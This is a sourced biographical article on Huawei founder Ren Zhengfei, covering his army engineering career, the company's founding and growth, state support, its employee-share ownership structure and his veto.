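# Ren Zhengfei: from army engineer to founder and chief executive of Huawei

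## Education and army service, 1944–1983

Ren Zhengfei (born 1944) is a Chinese engineer who founded Huawei in the southern city of Shenzhen in 1987 and, at 82, is still its chief executive. Huawei makes network equipment for telephone and internet operators, as well as smartphones and computer chips, including AI processors. Ren was almost 43 when he started the company. He had spent most of the previous 25 years as a student, a construction engineer and an army technician. Accounts of those years tend to be based, directly or indirectly, on what Ren himself has said.

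### Schooling in Guizhou and Chongqing

Ren grew up as the eldest of seven children in Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, where both his parents taught school. *House of Huawei* (2025), by the Washington Post reporter Eva Dou, describes the family in detail and reports that his father, Ren Moxun, kept the accounts of a Nationalist military factory during the war with Japan. This mattered a good deal later, because Mao Zedong's Communists drove the Nationalist party from power in 1949.

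Ren's father did well enough under the new government at first. Officials sent him to open a school for children of the Bouyei minority in 1950, and later put him in charge of a teachers' college. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for rapid industrialisation, then brought a famine that had reached the whole province by 1959. The Rens foraged for wild roots and ate castor beans, which made them ill. Ren had been an excellent pupil in middle school, but now he found it hard to concentrate, and in his second year of high school he had to retake his final exams.

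In 1963 Ren won a place at the Chongqing Institute of Civil Engineering and Architecture, which later became part of Chongqing University. It was a respectable provincial school, but ranked well below the famous universities of Beijing. Early in 1964, as Dou describes, Mao ordered universities to thin out their courses, so the professors turned lectures into handouts, gave open-book tests, and sent students to work on building sites. On 14 May 1966 students found all classes suspended. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the Communist Party, had begun, and some four thousand handwritten posters denouncing individuals soon covered the campus.

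Ren still graduated in 1968, with a degree in heating, gas supply and ventilation engineering, according to a passage of Dou's book quoted by the blogger Philip Greenspun (2026). He was lucky to be old enough to enroll before universities stopped admitting new students in 1966, which shut out his younger siblings. He taught himself electronics from textbooks, the Los Angeles Times reported in a 2019 investigation of Huawei.

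His father fared much worse. Students hauled him onto a platform in the school cafeteria with his hands tied and his face smeared with ink, and one of them beat him with a stick until it broke. Ren has said that his father was labelled a "capitalist roader", someone accused of steering China back to capitalism, and was at one point locked in a cow barn. By Ren's account, his father took more than ten years to clear his name. The disgrace also affected the children. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *The House of Huawei*, Dou said Ren later complained that however hard he worked, he missed promotions his peers received.

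### The factory at Liaoyang

Ren's best-known account of his army years comes from a round table with foreign journalists in January 2019. Huawei (2019) published the transcript, and the South China Morning Post's *Transcript* reproduces the company's text, so the wording below is Ren's as Huawei chose to release it.

In 1962, the worst year of China's cloth shortage, each person's ration was a third of a metre, enough only for patches. The central government wanted everyone to have at least one decent piece of clothing a year, and it decided to meet that goal with synthetic fibre. No Chinese company had automated controls of the standard that a synthetic fibre plant needed, so the state bought the equipment from a French firm, Technip Speichim. It chose a site for the plant at Liaoyang, in the cold north-east.

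According to Ren, the government then tried to mobilise local engineering teams to build the factory, but none answered the call, so it turned to the army. The unit it sent belonged to the engineering corps, the construction branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), which built large projects when China had few or no private builders. A source independent of Ren's memory confirms the army's assignment. The endnotes to Dou's book, which Penguin Random House (2025) has put online, cite the annals of a state construction bureau, which record that in May 1973 China's cabinet ordered the corps's 22nd Detachment to move from Xi'an to Liaoyang and take on the chemical-fibre factory.

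Soldiers could supply the labour, but by Ren's account they lacked the engineering skill to handle the French equipment, which created an opening for a university graduate like him. According to Huawei's official profile, *Mr. Ren Zhengfei*, he joined the corps in 1974 as a soldier and rose to technician and then engineer. He was one of the technical staff on a site covering dozens of square kilometres, and he neither planned the plant nor ran the project.

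The builders arrived in July or August and slept on the grass at first, then in huts that kept out little of the wind. Winter temperatures could fall to minus 28 degrees Celsius. They ate sorghum, and for six months of the year their only vegetables were cabbages and radishes they had pickled in concrete pots. Ren says he was still happy there. The engineers at Liaoyang had to read to understand how the machinery worked, at a time when reading too many books could get a person into trouble elsewhere in China.

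### The instrument

During the work, the engineers lacked a device for testing the French equipment. A technician from an automation institute in Shenyang told Ren that he had seen similar ones on a trip abroad and described what they looked like. Ren used this description to work out a design by what he calls mathematical inference. He was not certain of his reasoning, so he took it to Li Shijiu, a professor at Northeastern University, who confirmed it.

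In publications of the time, Ren called the device an "air pressure balance" or "floating-ball precision pressure generator". Instruments of this type produce a known pressure, which engineers can use to check other gauges. Compressed air holds up a ball that carries a known weight, and when the ball floats steadily, the upward push of the air equals the downward pull of the weight. The pressure is then p = mg/A, where m is the mass that the air supports, g is the acceleration of gravity and A is the effective area on which the air pushes. Engineers can measure mass and area very precisely, so they can also determine the pressure precisely. The work suited Ren's degree in gas supply and ventilation.

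Ren says that he "invented" the balance, but by his own account it was closer to a reconstruction, since foreign factories already had such instruments and he started from a description of one. It was still real engineering, and it is well documented. The Penguin Random House notes list a technical report on the trial production by his army unit in 1977, papers under his own name in 1978 and a book in 1979. They also list a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, published in the national newspaper Guangming Daily on 13 October 1977 under a headline naming Ren as the maker of the balance. All of these appeared about a decade before Huawei existed, when nobody had a reason to embellish its founder's biography.

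### The science conference and the Party

Ren attributes the national newspaper coverage of his pressure gauge to politics, and the dates support his explanation. In October 1976 the new leadership had arrested the "Gang of Four", the radicals around Mao whom it blamed for the worst of the Cultural Revolution, and it was looking for examples to show the value of science and technology. Ren says his "little invention" was "exaggerated into something really big" in newspapers, magazines and films. Dou told ChinaTalk that Ren was largely low-key in these years and not famous by any means. That is probably right for the general public, but a Xinhua story about his instrument is more attention than most engineers get.

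The publicity won Ren a seat at the National Science Conference in Beijing, which ran from 18 to 31 March 1978 with 5,586 delegates, according to Our China Story's *China's National Science Conference held in Beijing*. Deng Xiaoping, who was then becoming China's dominant leader, told the delegates that the days when the Gang of Four could persecute intellectuals were gone (Deng, 1978, *Speech At the Opening Ceremony of the National Conference On Science*). He also said that intellectuals were part of the working class. This mattered to Ren because his class background had held him back.

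Ren was not a member of the Communist Party when he was invited to a national conference. He says that even the head of an army cooking team had to be a member at that time, but that the case against his father, not his own work, had made it impossible for him to join. His supervisor thought it very odd that a conference delegate could not join the Party, and arranged with Party organisations to get him in.

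Ren dates his admission to the Communist Party to 1978. The Penguin Random House notes cite an army newspaper article that reported it on 14 February 1979. The dates are consistent if he joined late in 1978 or the newspaper was slow to report it. In either case, he was admitted only after the political climate had changed. He later described his years outside the Party as wasted time and called himself naive for not having understood compromise.

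Party membership allowed Ren to attend the 12th National Congress of the Communist Party in September 1982, one of the periodic meetings at which the Party approves its leadership and general line. Foreign journalists have asked him about the congress more than about the science conference, since a seat there can look like a sign of political standing. Ren says the Party wanted people who were young, professional, educated and revolutionary, and that he happened to meet the requirements. He was 37, but says he was too young to understand the reforms under discussion.

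### "A veteran without a military rank"

Ren's last army post was deputy director of a construction research institute with, in his words, "just twenty plus people". The post was at deputy-regimental level, a professional grade equivalent to deputy commander of a regiment but with no troops to command. In 1979 he signed a technical note from the research institute of his unit, Troop 00229, in the eastern city of Jinan. The corps had moved the unit there when its work at Liaoyang finished.

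Ren told the journalists that he had hoped to make lieutenant colonel before the cuts came but never did, and was therefore "just a veteran without a military rank". This is accurate, but the PLA had abolished ranks in 1965 and did not restore them until 1988, so nobody who served in those years held one. His grade, which was that of a mid-level technical manager, is a better guide to his standing.

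### Conflicting dates, and the base in Guizhou

According to Huawei's profile, Ren worked in the civil engineering industry until 1974, then served in the army until 1983, when the government disbanded the engineering corps. Some online sources date his service from 1970 to 1982.

The 1970 start date is unsourced and hard to reconcile with Ren's own account. He told the Los Angeles Times that he joined when the army was recruiting graduates to build the fibre factory, and the corps received its orders for Liaoyang only in 1973. He probably joined in 1974 or close to it.

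The date Ren left the army is less clear. Fortune (2019), reporting on the January round table, also gave 1982, and slides that Huawei showed to Wall Street Journal reporters that November put his move to Shenzhen in the same year. The company's own profile, however, gives 1983 as the year he left the army. The discrepancy is minor, and may arise because the corps took many months to disband and people count from different points in the process.

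The profile describes his work between graduation and 1974 only as being in the "civil engineering industry". According to Dou's book, he spent those years working on a secret military production site in Guizhou. Tsering's *Book Review*, an academic review of the book, describes the site as a classified project codenamed 011, and The Irish Times' *House of Huawei review* says he spent years helping to build it. Base 011 made aircraft and was part of a programme that moved defence factories deep inland, where an enemy would find them harder to reach.

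Dou's notes on the base cite a provincial gazetteer and the recollections of people who worked there. The notes on Ren's part in it cite what he told the Wall Street Journal in 2019 and Huawei's written answers to the same newspaper, so the evidence for this episode, too, comes largely from Ren and his company. The notes also give the history of a state construction company, apparently Ren's employer, that was founded in Chongqing and carried out projects in Guizhou before moving to Wuhan in 1970.

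If so, the profile and the book do not really contradict each other, because Ren was a civilian builder working on a weapons plant. The profile's wording would then be true, but it leaves out that the plant was for weapons, which a foreign security official would most want to know.

### Was any of it intelligence work?

Some foreign governments have long suspected that Ren's army service involved intelligence work. US officials cited by the Los Angeles Times describe him as a former high-ranking intelligence officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which Huawei flatly rejects. *A New Direction for China's Defense Industry* (Medeiros, Cliff and colleagues, 2005) is more specific. Written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US military, it calls Ren a former director of the Information Engineering Academy of the PLA's General Staff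 Department, a body with responsibilities in telecommunications.

The RAND claim that Ren headed an academy under the General Staff fits badly with all the datable evidence. His publications from 1977 to 1981 place him in the engineering corps, first at Liaoyang and then at Jinan, and all concern the measurement of pressure. Heading an academy would also have been a far bigger job than his post as deputy director of a construction institute with some twenty staff. The RAND passage dates Huawei's founding to 1988, a year late, which casts doubt on its other details about him.

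The papers cannot fully rule out that Ren worked in intelligence or signals. One of them, a profile of Ren in an army newspaper of October 1978, is cited from a filing that Huawei made to the US communications regulator in 2020, and Huawei chose what to include. The last of the technical papers dates from March 1981, so his final two years in uniform are thinly documented. But the journals and the Guangming Daily report are independent of Huawei, and they show him working as an engineer on industrial instruments. No public document from the period places him in intelligence or signals work.

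## Founding Huawei and building a telecom and chip company, 1983–2018

Ren left the army for Shenzhen, a fast-growing city on the Hong Kong border where the government was trying out a market economy. He was almost 40 and had only worked under central planning. He told the German broadcaster ARD that he arrived in 1984, though Huawei has also dated the move to 1982. According to Huawei's official profile, he worked at the logistics base of the Shenzhen South Sea Oil Corporation and founded his own company because he was dissatisfied with the job.

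The profile leaves out a loss that Ren has mentioned more than once. *Who is Ren Zhengfei?*, another profile published online, quotes an essay in which he says he started as a manager at an electronics company and had a setback "because I was cheated by others". He told Bloomberg in May 2019 that he lost a lot of money by trusting people too much, and that he read law books because he could not afford a lawyer. Chinese biographers add that the electronics company belonged to the oil group, that a businessman cheated Ren out of more than 2 million yuan, and that he resigned over it. His monthly pay before the move had been less than 100 yuan. Ren gave no figure for the loss in either account, so the amount is less certain than the loss itself.

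### The founding money

According to Huawei's transcript of the January 2019 round table, Ren said that he and his wife received CNY 3,000 in compensation from the army, that Shenzhen required a new company to have at least CNY 20,000 in registered capital, and that he pooled CNY 21,000 (about $5,600 at the time) from several people. In *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with BBC*, which Huawei also published, he put the compensation at about a fifth of the capital, which would be CNY 4,200. Huawei says that Ren and five other investors each paid in CNY 3,500, for a total of CNY 21,000, so he may have meant a sixth.

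In 2019, more than thirty years after the event, Huawei gave the Los Angeles Times the names and occupations of the other five investors. It said that the five, surnamed Zhang, Wu, Chen, Mei and Shen, had invested as private individuals. Dou's notes take Mei's and Shen's job titles from Chinese publications of the 1990s, so some evidence about the investors does not come from the company. The notes on Mei are followed by a yearbook entry on Three Rivers Electronics, a South Sea Oil company, so he may have been a contact from Ren's old job. All five gradually withdrew their money.

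No public document shows that the investors were really private. But the capital was barely above the legal minimum, and a hidden state backer would probably have put in more.

### Other people's switches, then its own

Huawei registered in September 1987. That year, a Shenzhen magazine counted 48 non-governmental technology companies in the city. Huawei tried selling industrial instruments, then found a better business in private branch exchanges, small switches that connect calls between hotel rooms or office desks and let them share a few outside lines. It resold models from Hong Kong and one, the BH-01, from a supplier in nearby Zhuhai.

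At some point Zhuhai stopped supplying the BH-01, and Huawei developed a rival, the BH-03. Dou could not establish which happened first, so Huawei may have built its own switch because it had nothing left to sell, or lost its supplier because it was becoming a competitor. According to a 1990 yearbook, the Shenzhen branch of a state equipment company, the China Post and Telecommunications Equipment Corporation, began working with Huawei on the BH-03 in 1989. Huawei's workers were assembling switches by September 1991, and the first BH-03s shipped at the end of that year.

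The next switch, the HJD48, connected up to 48 telephones and is often described as the first that Huawei truly developed itself. Guo Ping, an engineer who later became one of Huawei's most senior executives, led the project. In an early report, Huawei recommended the HJD48 to hotels, which could use its password billing, and to police and border guards.

Ren was short of cash throughout. He borrowed at very high interest and paid staff half their wages, recording the rest as debt that later became shares under the employee shareholding scheme. More than 270 employees attended the annual meeting in early 1993, so the often-repeated claim that Huawei had 600 researchers in 1990 is hard to believe.

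This early engineering may not have been entirely original. *The Paradox of a National Champion* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a review of Dou's book, quotes Ren as saying that "imitation was legalized" in those years. On this reading, the lax law of the time let Huawei combine the study of foreign products with heavy spending on research.

### The analogue mistake and the digital exchange

Private exchanges were a smaller market than the public network, where local telephone bureaus needed exchanges that could serve a whole town. Huawei launched the JK1000 for the public network in May 1993 but sold only a little over 200. It was a program-controlled switch, meaning a computer set up the calls, but it still carried voices as analogue signals. Other manufacturers had already moved to digital switches.

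In an analogue exchange, each call is a continuously varying electric current that needs its own path. A digital exchange measures the current 8,000 times a second and records each measurement as an eight-bit number, so each call takes 64,000 bits per second. Many calls can then share a wire, each in its own time slot, and the exchange connects two callers by copying numbers from one slot to another. This saves a lot of hardware as the number of lines grows. Sound quality also declines less over distance, because equipment along the way can regenerate the numbers exactly, whereas an amplifier boosts the noise along with the voice.

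Huawei was developing its digital exchange, the C&C08, before the analogue JK1000 went on sale. Every Chinese history of the company seems to tell the story that Ren told his engineers he would jump out of a fifth-floor window if they failed. Later accounts date the meeting to 19 April 1993, but one of the earlier mentions Dou found is in a 2012 book, so writers may have embellished the story over time. If the date is right, Ren had already staked the company on digital technology a month before the JK1000 came out.

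The C&C08 followed later in 1993, and a version for ten thousand lines had passed its production appraisal by April 1995. According to a book by Jonathan Pelson, cited in Dou's notes, Frank D'Amelio, an executive at the American manufacturer Lucent, thought the C&C08's layout and design were nearly identical to those of AT&T's 5E exchange. Lucent had taken over AT&T's equipment business and was a competitor of Huawei. The similar layout fits with Ren's remark about imitation but does not prove that Huawei copied software.

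Lucent, France's Alcatel and Canada's Nortel were strong in the big cities, so Huawei started in poor rural regions, where its sales force went from village to village from 1992. It placed its C&C08 exchange in small towns before trying larger ones. It charged less than the foreign companies, offered more service and was more willing to adapt the product. Rural bureaus were probably also more willing to try an unknown supplier, since a failure there would cut off fewer people. Huawei could then use each working exchange as an example when selling to the next, larger customer.

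### Drill, a constitution and IBM

As Huawei grew, Ren could no longer run it from the factory floor. According to The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025), another review of Dou's book, his army work had little to do with Huawei's business but deeply influenced how he managed it. New recruits did army-style drill, and Ren talked to his staff about an "iron army" and "wolf culture". In early 1996 the heads of the marketing department all resigned at a ceremony where Ren gave a speech, and had to compete for their posts again. Managers who had been good at selling to villages were not guaranteed jobs running sales to cities.

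In March 1996 Ren also asked a group of professors to draft what he called the Huawei Basic Law, a statement of the company's aims and principles. It was ready by 1998 and defined Huawei's purpose as becoming a leading world-class enterprise in its field, not earning as much as possible for shareholders. Dou told ChinaTalk that Ren was then adamant that Huawei should stick to telecom equipment, because he thought a conglomerate would end up good at nothing.

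The Basic Law did not explain how to get a product out on time, so Ren hired consultants from IBM, the American computer company, to teach Huawei how to schedule launches, meet production targets and manage suppliers. The main change was to product development. Engineers had tended to design a product and then hand it to the factory and the sales force. Under IBM's method, a team from engineering, manufacturing, sales and finance took each product from the initial idea to the market, and senior managers decided at fixed checkpoints whether to keep funding it. They could therefore cancel a project with no customers before the product was built, whereas the JK1000 had failed only after it reached the market.

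It is hard to say how much of Huawei's later success came from these reforms. Ren gives more weight to effort and pay. He told Bloomberg that Huawei's employees worked while others were having coffee, and that sharing the company's earnings attracted good scientists.

### Going abroad

Ren planned to expand first into neighbouring Hong Kong, then into Russia and South America, then into Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and finally into rich countries. This was much the same approach as in China. In Hong Kong, Huawei won a contract in 1996 or 1997 from Hutchison, the billionaire Li Ka-shing's conglomerate. Dou told ChinaTalk that China's Foreign Ministry helped Huawei get to a trade show in Russia and win a very small first contract there. In April 1997 Ren travelled to the Russian city of Ufa to sign a joint venture.

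Some of Huawei's early customers were in countries that large Western companies avoided, including Iraq, Iran, Afghanistan and North Korea. This business brought Huawei its first serious trouble with Washington. In the early 2000s it was helping Iraq lay underground fibre-optic lines, which are much harder to tap than the radio links that US intelligence had been listening to. According to Dou, President George W. Bush ordered the installations bombed to push the Iraqi military back onto radio.

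Huawei's business in rich countries started later and grew quickly. Its foreign orders overtook its domestic sales in 2005, the year it became an approved supplier to Vodafone, the British mobile operator. In 2009 it delivered one of the world's first commercial 4G networks, in Oslo. It entered Fortune's list of the 500 largest companies in July 2010 with annual sales of $21.8 billion, and in 2012 it passed Sweden's Ericsson as the largest maker of telecom equipment.

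The main exception was the United States. Ren had gone there in 1992 to learn from its companies, paying his bills from $30,000 in cash that he carried in a briefcase, according to BusinessTech. In 2008 Huawei's business there amounted to only $200 million, and most of that disappeared after a congressional panel called the company a security risk in 2012. Sales elsewhere more than made up for the loss. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. crisis latest test, Huawei chief says* (2019) reports 2018 revenue of $105 billion, up almost 20 percent from the year before, and a workforce of 180,000.

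### Cisco's lawsuit

The American company Cisco Systems was the leading maker of routers, which direct data between computer networks. In January 2003 it sued Huawei in a federal court in Marshall, Texas, accusing it of copying. A neutral expert found Cisco's source code in Huawei's products. During the case, Huawei formed a joint venture with 3Com, an American rival of Cisco, which gave it a reputable partner in the same market. Cisco agreed to drop the suit in July 2004.

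When Bloomberg asked Ren in 2019 about the Cisco case and two later ones, he answered that the courts had heard them all and that "we should respect the courts' judgments". His answer is misleading about the Cisco case, because the two companies settled and no court ruled on whether Huawei had copied.

At Huawei's criminal trial in New York in 2026, the company's lawyer Brian Heberlig acknowledged that lines of Cisco code had turned up in Huawei's software (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). He said Huawei had responded by recalling the routers it had sold in the United States, offering customers Cisco routers instead, and building a culture of compliance. The defence blamed isolated wrongdoing by a few employees.

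On 24 November 2026 the jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Prosecutors' alleged thefts included the Cisco routers and part of a testing robot that a Huawei worker took from a T-Mobile laboratory (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that it had operated as a criminal enterprise, and the company says it will appeal the convictions. Because the conspiracy charge involved five victim companies, it is unclear from the verdict alone what the jurors concluded about the Cisco code. The two sides no longer dispute that the code was there, but they still disagree about whether it reflected how Huawei did business.

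### Phones and chips

Ren was reluctant to move Huawei into mobile phones in the 2000s because he thought the company was spreading itself too thin, but his deputies persuaded him. Phones turned out to help Huawei's network equipment business. Operators that bought network equipment also sold phones in their shops, and in Europe a cheap handset raised fewer security worries than a base station. Huawei could therefore get to know an operator by selling it phones and later sell it network equipment. By 2019 Huawei had passed Apple to become the second-largest smartphone brand.

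Huawei was already designing some chips for its own switches in the early 1990s, and in 2004 it turned its chip design department into a subsidiary, HiSilicon. Dou gives cost as one reason for designing chips in-house, since Huawei could make some simple ones for much less than foreign suppliers charged. She thinks security was probably another, because it would have reassured officials that a Chinese company designed the chips in Chinese networks. Ren was calling chipmaking a "national activity" as early as the 1990s. Many of HiSilicon's early chips went into surveillance cameras.

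By 2018 HiSilicon also designed the Kirin processors that ran Huawei's best phones, the modems that connected them to the network, and chips for base stations. That October Huawei announced Ascend, its line of AI processors. But HiSilicon had no factories and depended on outside manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, to make its most advanced designs.

In May 2019, days after the US government had put Huawei on its Entity List, HiSilicon's head told staff that for years they had been building "spare tires" in case foreign suppliers ever cut the company off. That was clearly part of the plan, but the description also suited the events of that month, and in ordinary times Huawei used many of these chips because they were cheaper or better. Ren told Bloomberg the same month that Huawei made half of the chips it used and bought the other half from American companies, so its own chips were far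 from covering all its needs.

### How much did the state help?

Ren attributes Huawei's growth to hard work by a private company, and he insists that no government department owns any of its shares. But a state can also help a company without owning shares in it, and there is more evidence that Huawei received that kind of help.

In June 1994 Ren was among the heads of eight Shenzhen companies who met Jiang Zemin, China's top leader. Ren later wrote in Huawei's staff newspaper that he told Jiang a country without its own program-controlled switches was like one without an army. That November Shenzhen's government congratulated Huawei, China Merchants Bank and a telephone bureau in Hubei province on the first sale of switches with domestic buyer's credit. The bank lent the customer the purchase price, to be repaid over time, so Huawei got its money at once. This was valuable to Huawei, which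 had been borrowing at very high interest rates. Huawei also won a contract to build the army's first national telecom network, which one employee described as a small piece of business that mattered a lot for the company's relationships.

In 1996, the Chinese government began openly supporting domestic equipment makers and restricting their foreign competitors. Premier Li Peng and Vice-Premier Zhu Rongji inspected Huawei that year. Chakrabarti even calls the company a creation of political patronage.

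Other companies received at least as much patronage, which complicates that view. Beijing originally favoured state-owned manufacturers such as Great Dragon, and Ren was wary even of state bank loans because of the conditions attached, as Dou and her hosts discussed on ChinaTalk. A retired Shenzhen official recalled in a memoir that state-owned companies complained to him that he was supporting Huawei and not them. He replied that they had been getting subsidies for years and should look at themselves if they still could not compete. The anecdote shows that the city did help Huawei, but also that companies with more help lost to it.

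State money probably made more difference abroad. In 2004 the state-owned China Development Bank opened a $10 billion credit line for foreign customers who bought Huawei's equipment, and in 2009 it raised this to $30 billion. The Wall Street Journal estimated total state support at about $46 billion in loans and other help plus $25 billion in tax cuts, an estimate Huawei disputes. The total overstates what Huawei itself received, because loans have to be repaid and the credit lines went to its customers. Still, phone operators in poor countries often cannot buy a network without a loan, and Huawei's foreign orders overtook its domestic sales the year after the first credit line opened.

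## Titles, ownership and public silence before 2019

According to Huawei's official profile, Ren has been chief executive since 1988. Lev-Ram (2013), in *Huawei has been far from silent*, dates his tenure from the company's founding instead. Huawei registered in September 1987, so the two dates may be only months apart. Ren kept the title while gradually handing the daily running of the company to other executives.

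### A chief executive among rotating chairs

By 2013 Ren had introduced what Lev-Ram calls an unusual structure, in which three executives took six-month turns as "rotating acting CEO" while he stayed the official chief executive. The three were Xu Zhijun, Hu Houkun and Guo Ping, who had led the HJD48 project. Sun Yafang chaired the board from 1999 until March 2018, when Liang Hua succeeded her. TechCentral's *Will Huawei's real leader please stand up* (2018) reports that in the same reshuffle four executives became deputy chairs, and three of them also became rotating chairs. Ren, who had been a deputy chairman, remained chief executive and an ordinary member of the board.

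Ren explained the system to foreign journalists in January 2019. The rotating chair on duty is Huawei's highest leader for six months, but can only make proposals. The three rotating chairs discuss each proposal, then a seven-member executive committee votes on it, and then the full board does. Liang's job as chairman is to preside over the body that represents the shareholding staff and to see that the board follows the company's rules. Ren did not say where the chief executive fits into this sequence.

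Ren's position on the board looks modest. Huawei's *Corporate Governance*, a web page updated in 2026, still lists Liang as chairman, with Xu, Wang Tao and Ren's daughter Meng Wanzhou as deputy chairs. It lists Ren among the ordinary directors, below four executive directors, although his profile page calls him "Director, CEO". On paper, the 17-member board appoints and removes senior managers, so it could dismiss him.

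### How staff came to hold shares

Huawei did not look like a private company in its early years. The legal scholar Colin Hawes, in *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, says that Ren and his partners paid a state enterprise in Shenzhen to register the firm as one of its "collective" subsidiaries, because customers were more likely to pay a supplier that seemed to have the city government's backing. This practice was known as wearing a "red cap". Surveys from the early 1990s found that between 50 and 80 percent of China's collective enterprises were really private. Huawei gave up its collective status in 1997.

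Huawei staff were already buying shares in the 1990s. Employees from that period told Chinese writers that their shares carried no votes and that they could not sell them to anyone else. If they left, Huawei bought the shares back at one yuan each. Few wanted to leave, since the annual return was around 70 percent, and some called the shares "golden handcuffs". The scheme gave Ren capital and helped him retain engineers, while he and a small circle of managers kept control.

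Huawei's present ownership structure came out of local regulation. In 1997 Shenzhen told companies with employee shares to set up committees to manage the shares. These committees could not legally own anything, so under the rules each company's trade union registered as the shareholder on the employees' behalf. In 2001 Huawei's staff exchanged their old shares for "virtual" ones, and in 2003 the scheme moved to a new holding company. Hawes thinks the earlier arrangements were slapdash. Former employees have said they signed blank sheets of paper, to which the company later added shareholder resolutions.

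Only current employees may buy the shares. Each year they can ask Huawei to buy back part of their holding. When they leave, they must normally give up the rest, unless they are at least 45 and have worked there for eight years. Huawei sets the price from the net assets per share in its audited accounts.

Holders vote only on the membership of a Representatives' Commission of up to 115 people, who serve for five years. According to Huawei's *Shareholders & Representatives*, staff have one vote per share in this election. The commission elects the board of directors and a supervisory board, with each member having one vote, and approves the distribution of profits and the issue of new shares. Ren is a member of the commission.

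The election of January 2019 took about a year to prepare, by Ren's account. Departments nominated candidates, and higher levels of the company discussed and shortened the list several times, until just over 200 names remained. Staff then voted at 416 polling stations around the world, with a real choice, but only among people their managers had already approved. Hawes adds that 32 of the commission's 115 seats are "default" seats, presumably for senior managers, and that senior staff have more votes because they hold more shares. Huawei (2019) calls the commission its highest decision-making body, but the commission met once in 2023, whereas the board of directors met 13 times in 2025. The board must therefore make most of the decisions in practice.

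### Ren's stake and his veto

Ren's own stake is small and has been shrinking. Reports put it at 1.42 percent in 2010. In January 2019 he gave it as 1.14 percent and said it could fall further, since Steve Jobs had held only 0.58 percent of Apple. Huawei's *Corporate Fact Sheet* puts it at nearly 0.59 percent at the end of 2025. Ren's stake could have shrunk without his selling any shares, because Huawei regularly issues new ones to staff. The number of holders rose from 96,768 in January 2019 to 169,054, including retired employees.

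Ren still holds about a thousand times as much as the average participant. If Huawei had paid out all of its 2025 net profit of CNY 68 billion, he would have received around CNY 400 million.

A stake of this size would not let him outvote anybody, so his formal power rests on a veto. The company's governance page does not mention the veto, but Jiang Xisheng, the chief secretary of Huawei's board, confirmed it to reporters in April 2019. He said that the Articles of Governance, the company's internal constitution, define where Ren can use it. His examples were capital increases, changes to the capital structure, amendments to the articles and other key governance documents, and the nomination of candidates for the two boards. Jiang stressed that Ren can block such decisions but cannot make them alone, and would use the veto only if he had to.

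Ren's veto is limited, but it covers the matters that decide who controls Huawei. Nobody can stand for the board if he objects. Because the veto extends to changes in the articles, he can presumably block any attempt to take it away from him. Jiang's list leaves out ordinary business decisions, such as which products to make or which markets to enter. Jiang says Ren influences those by persuasion, through speeches that the company circulates every few days.

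According to Hawes, Huawei added a rule in 2013 under which employees with a combined 15 percent of the votes can also block important decisions, though he is not certain that the company has put it into practice.

### Who owns Huawei?

In April 2019 an economist in Vietnam and an American law professor argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke, 2019) that Huawei's employees do not own the company. They started from China's corporate records, which show that a holding company owns all of Huawei Technologies, the operating company. The holding company has two registered shareholders, Ren with about 1 percent and a trade-union committee with about 99 percent.

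Balding and Clarke think the staff have a contract that entitles them to part of the profits. Virtual shares carry no vote at the shareholders' meeting of either company, and nobody can transfer them. Huawei had said something similar in a letter to a Shanghai court that was dividing a couple's assets in 2018. Because a company that breaks a contract usually owes no more than damages, Balding and Clarke think Huawei could also take away the right to elect the commission.

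The more contentious part of their argument concerns the trade union. When a Chinese union dissolves, its remaining assets go to the union organisation above it. Union officials answer to the same hierarchy, which is headed by a national federation that the Communist Party controls. They concluded that Huawei is in effect state-owned if the committee is a genuine union and works as Chinese unions are supposed to. They did not claim to have shown that the committee meets these conditions. They had found no public document on how it makes decisions, and said it was up to Huawei to explain.

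Huawei responded ten days later by having Jiang speak to the foreign press. He said the union has two separate functions. As a union, it runs basketball, badminton and photography clubs under a seven-person committee. As a shareholder, it acts through the Representatives' Commission, and the committee has no say in what it does. Huawei uses the union because a Chinese limited company can register at most 50 shareholders and an unlisted stock corporation 200, while Huawei then had more than 90,000. The authorities would not register the commission as a shareholder, but they would accept a union. Jiang said employees had paid for their shares, would bear any loss and would receive what was left if the company closed.

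The best evidence for Huawei's claim that the state does not own it comes from outside the company. According to Hawes, Shenzhen's 1997 rules did not let a union make decisions about the shares it held for employees. Jiang also pointed to the insurer Ping An, which had used a union to hold employee shares in the same way. When Ping An went public, its employees kept their stake and the higher-level union got nothing. Hawes found no credible evidence that anyone outside Huawei had ever chosen its directors.

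The separation inside the union is less clear than Jiang suggested. Three of the seven committee members sat on Huawei's supervisory board, and all but one were also members of the commission. Huawei's union sends part of its funds to the Shenzhen federation of unions, which audits it every year. Jiang said he did not know how that federation related to the bodies above it, although the briefing was meant to settle the question.

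Balding and Clarke have the stronger case on the employees' legal position. Chinese courts have regularly ruled against employees who claimed to own real shares, as a reply apparently by Balding notes in Pekingnology's *Prof. Balding has (apparently) responded to this newsletter on Huawei*. But Balding and Clarke probably went too far in writing that staff have no claim on retained profits. If Huawei buys shares back at their net asset value, as Jiang's account of the pricing implies, retained profits raise the price a departing employee gets. Nobody has tested who would be paid in a liquidation.

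*Is Huawei Really Employee Owned?* (2019), by the American employee-ownership group NCEO, takes a reasonable middle position. It summarises the paper as finding that the staff have nearly all of the economic value but no control. "No control" is a little strong, since the staff elect the commission. Hawes seems closer to the evidence in saying that the employees own Huawei collectively and that senior managers, above all Ren, have the most influence over it. He does not find this sinister, since the founders of Facebook and Google also kept control through shares with extra votes. But those founders' voting rights are set out in public filings, while Huawei described Ren's veto in detail only when reporters asked.

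### Silence and suspicion

For most of Huawei's first 25 years, Ren did not speak to the press, but by his own account he talks to different teams inside the company almost every day. In Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with CBS* (2019), he said that he preferred to focus on internal management and that publicity should come from the rotating chairs, "people who actually do the work".

That cannot explain the years before the rotation began. Another of Ren's remarks in the same interview may explain them better. He said Huawei used to sell only to about 300 large telecom companies and became widely known when it started making consumer products. A company with 300 customers can talk to each of them directly, and its founder has little to gain from being famous.

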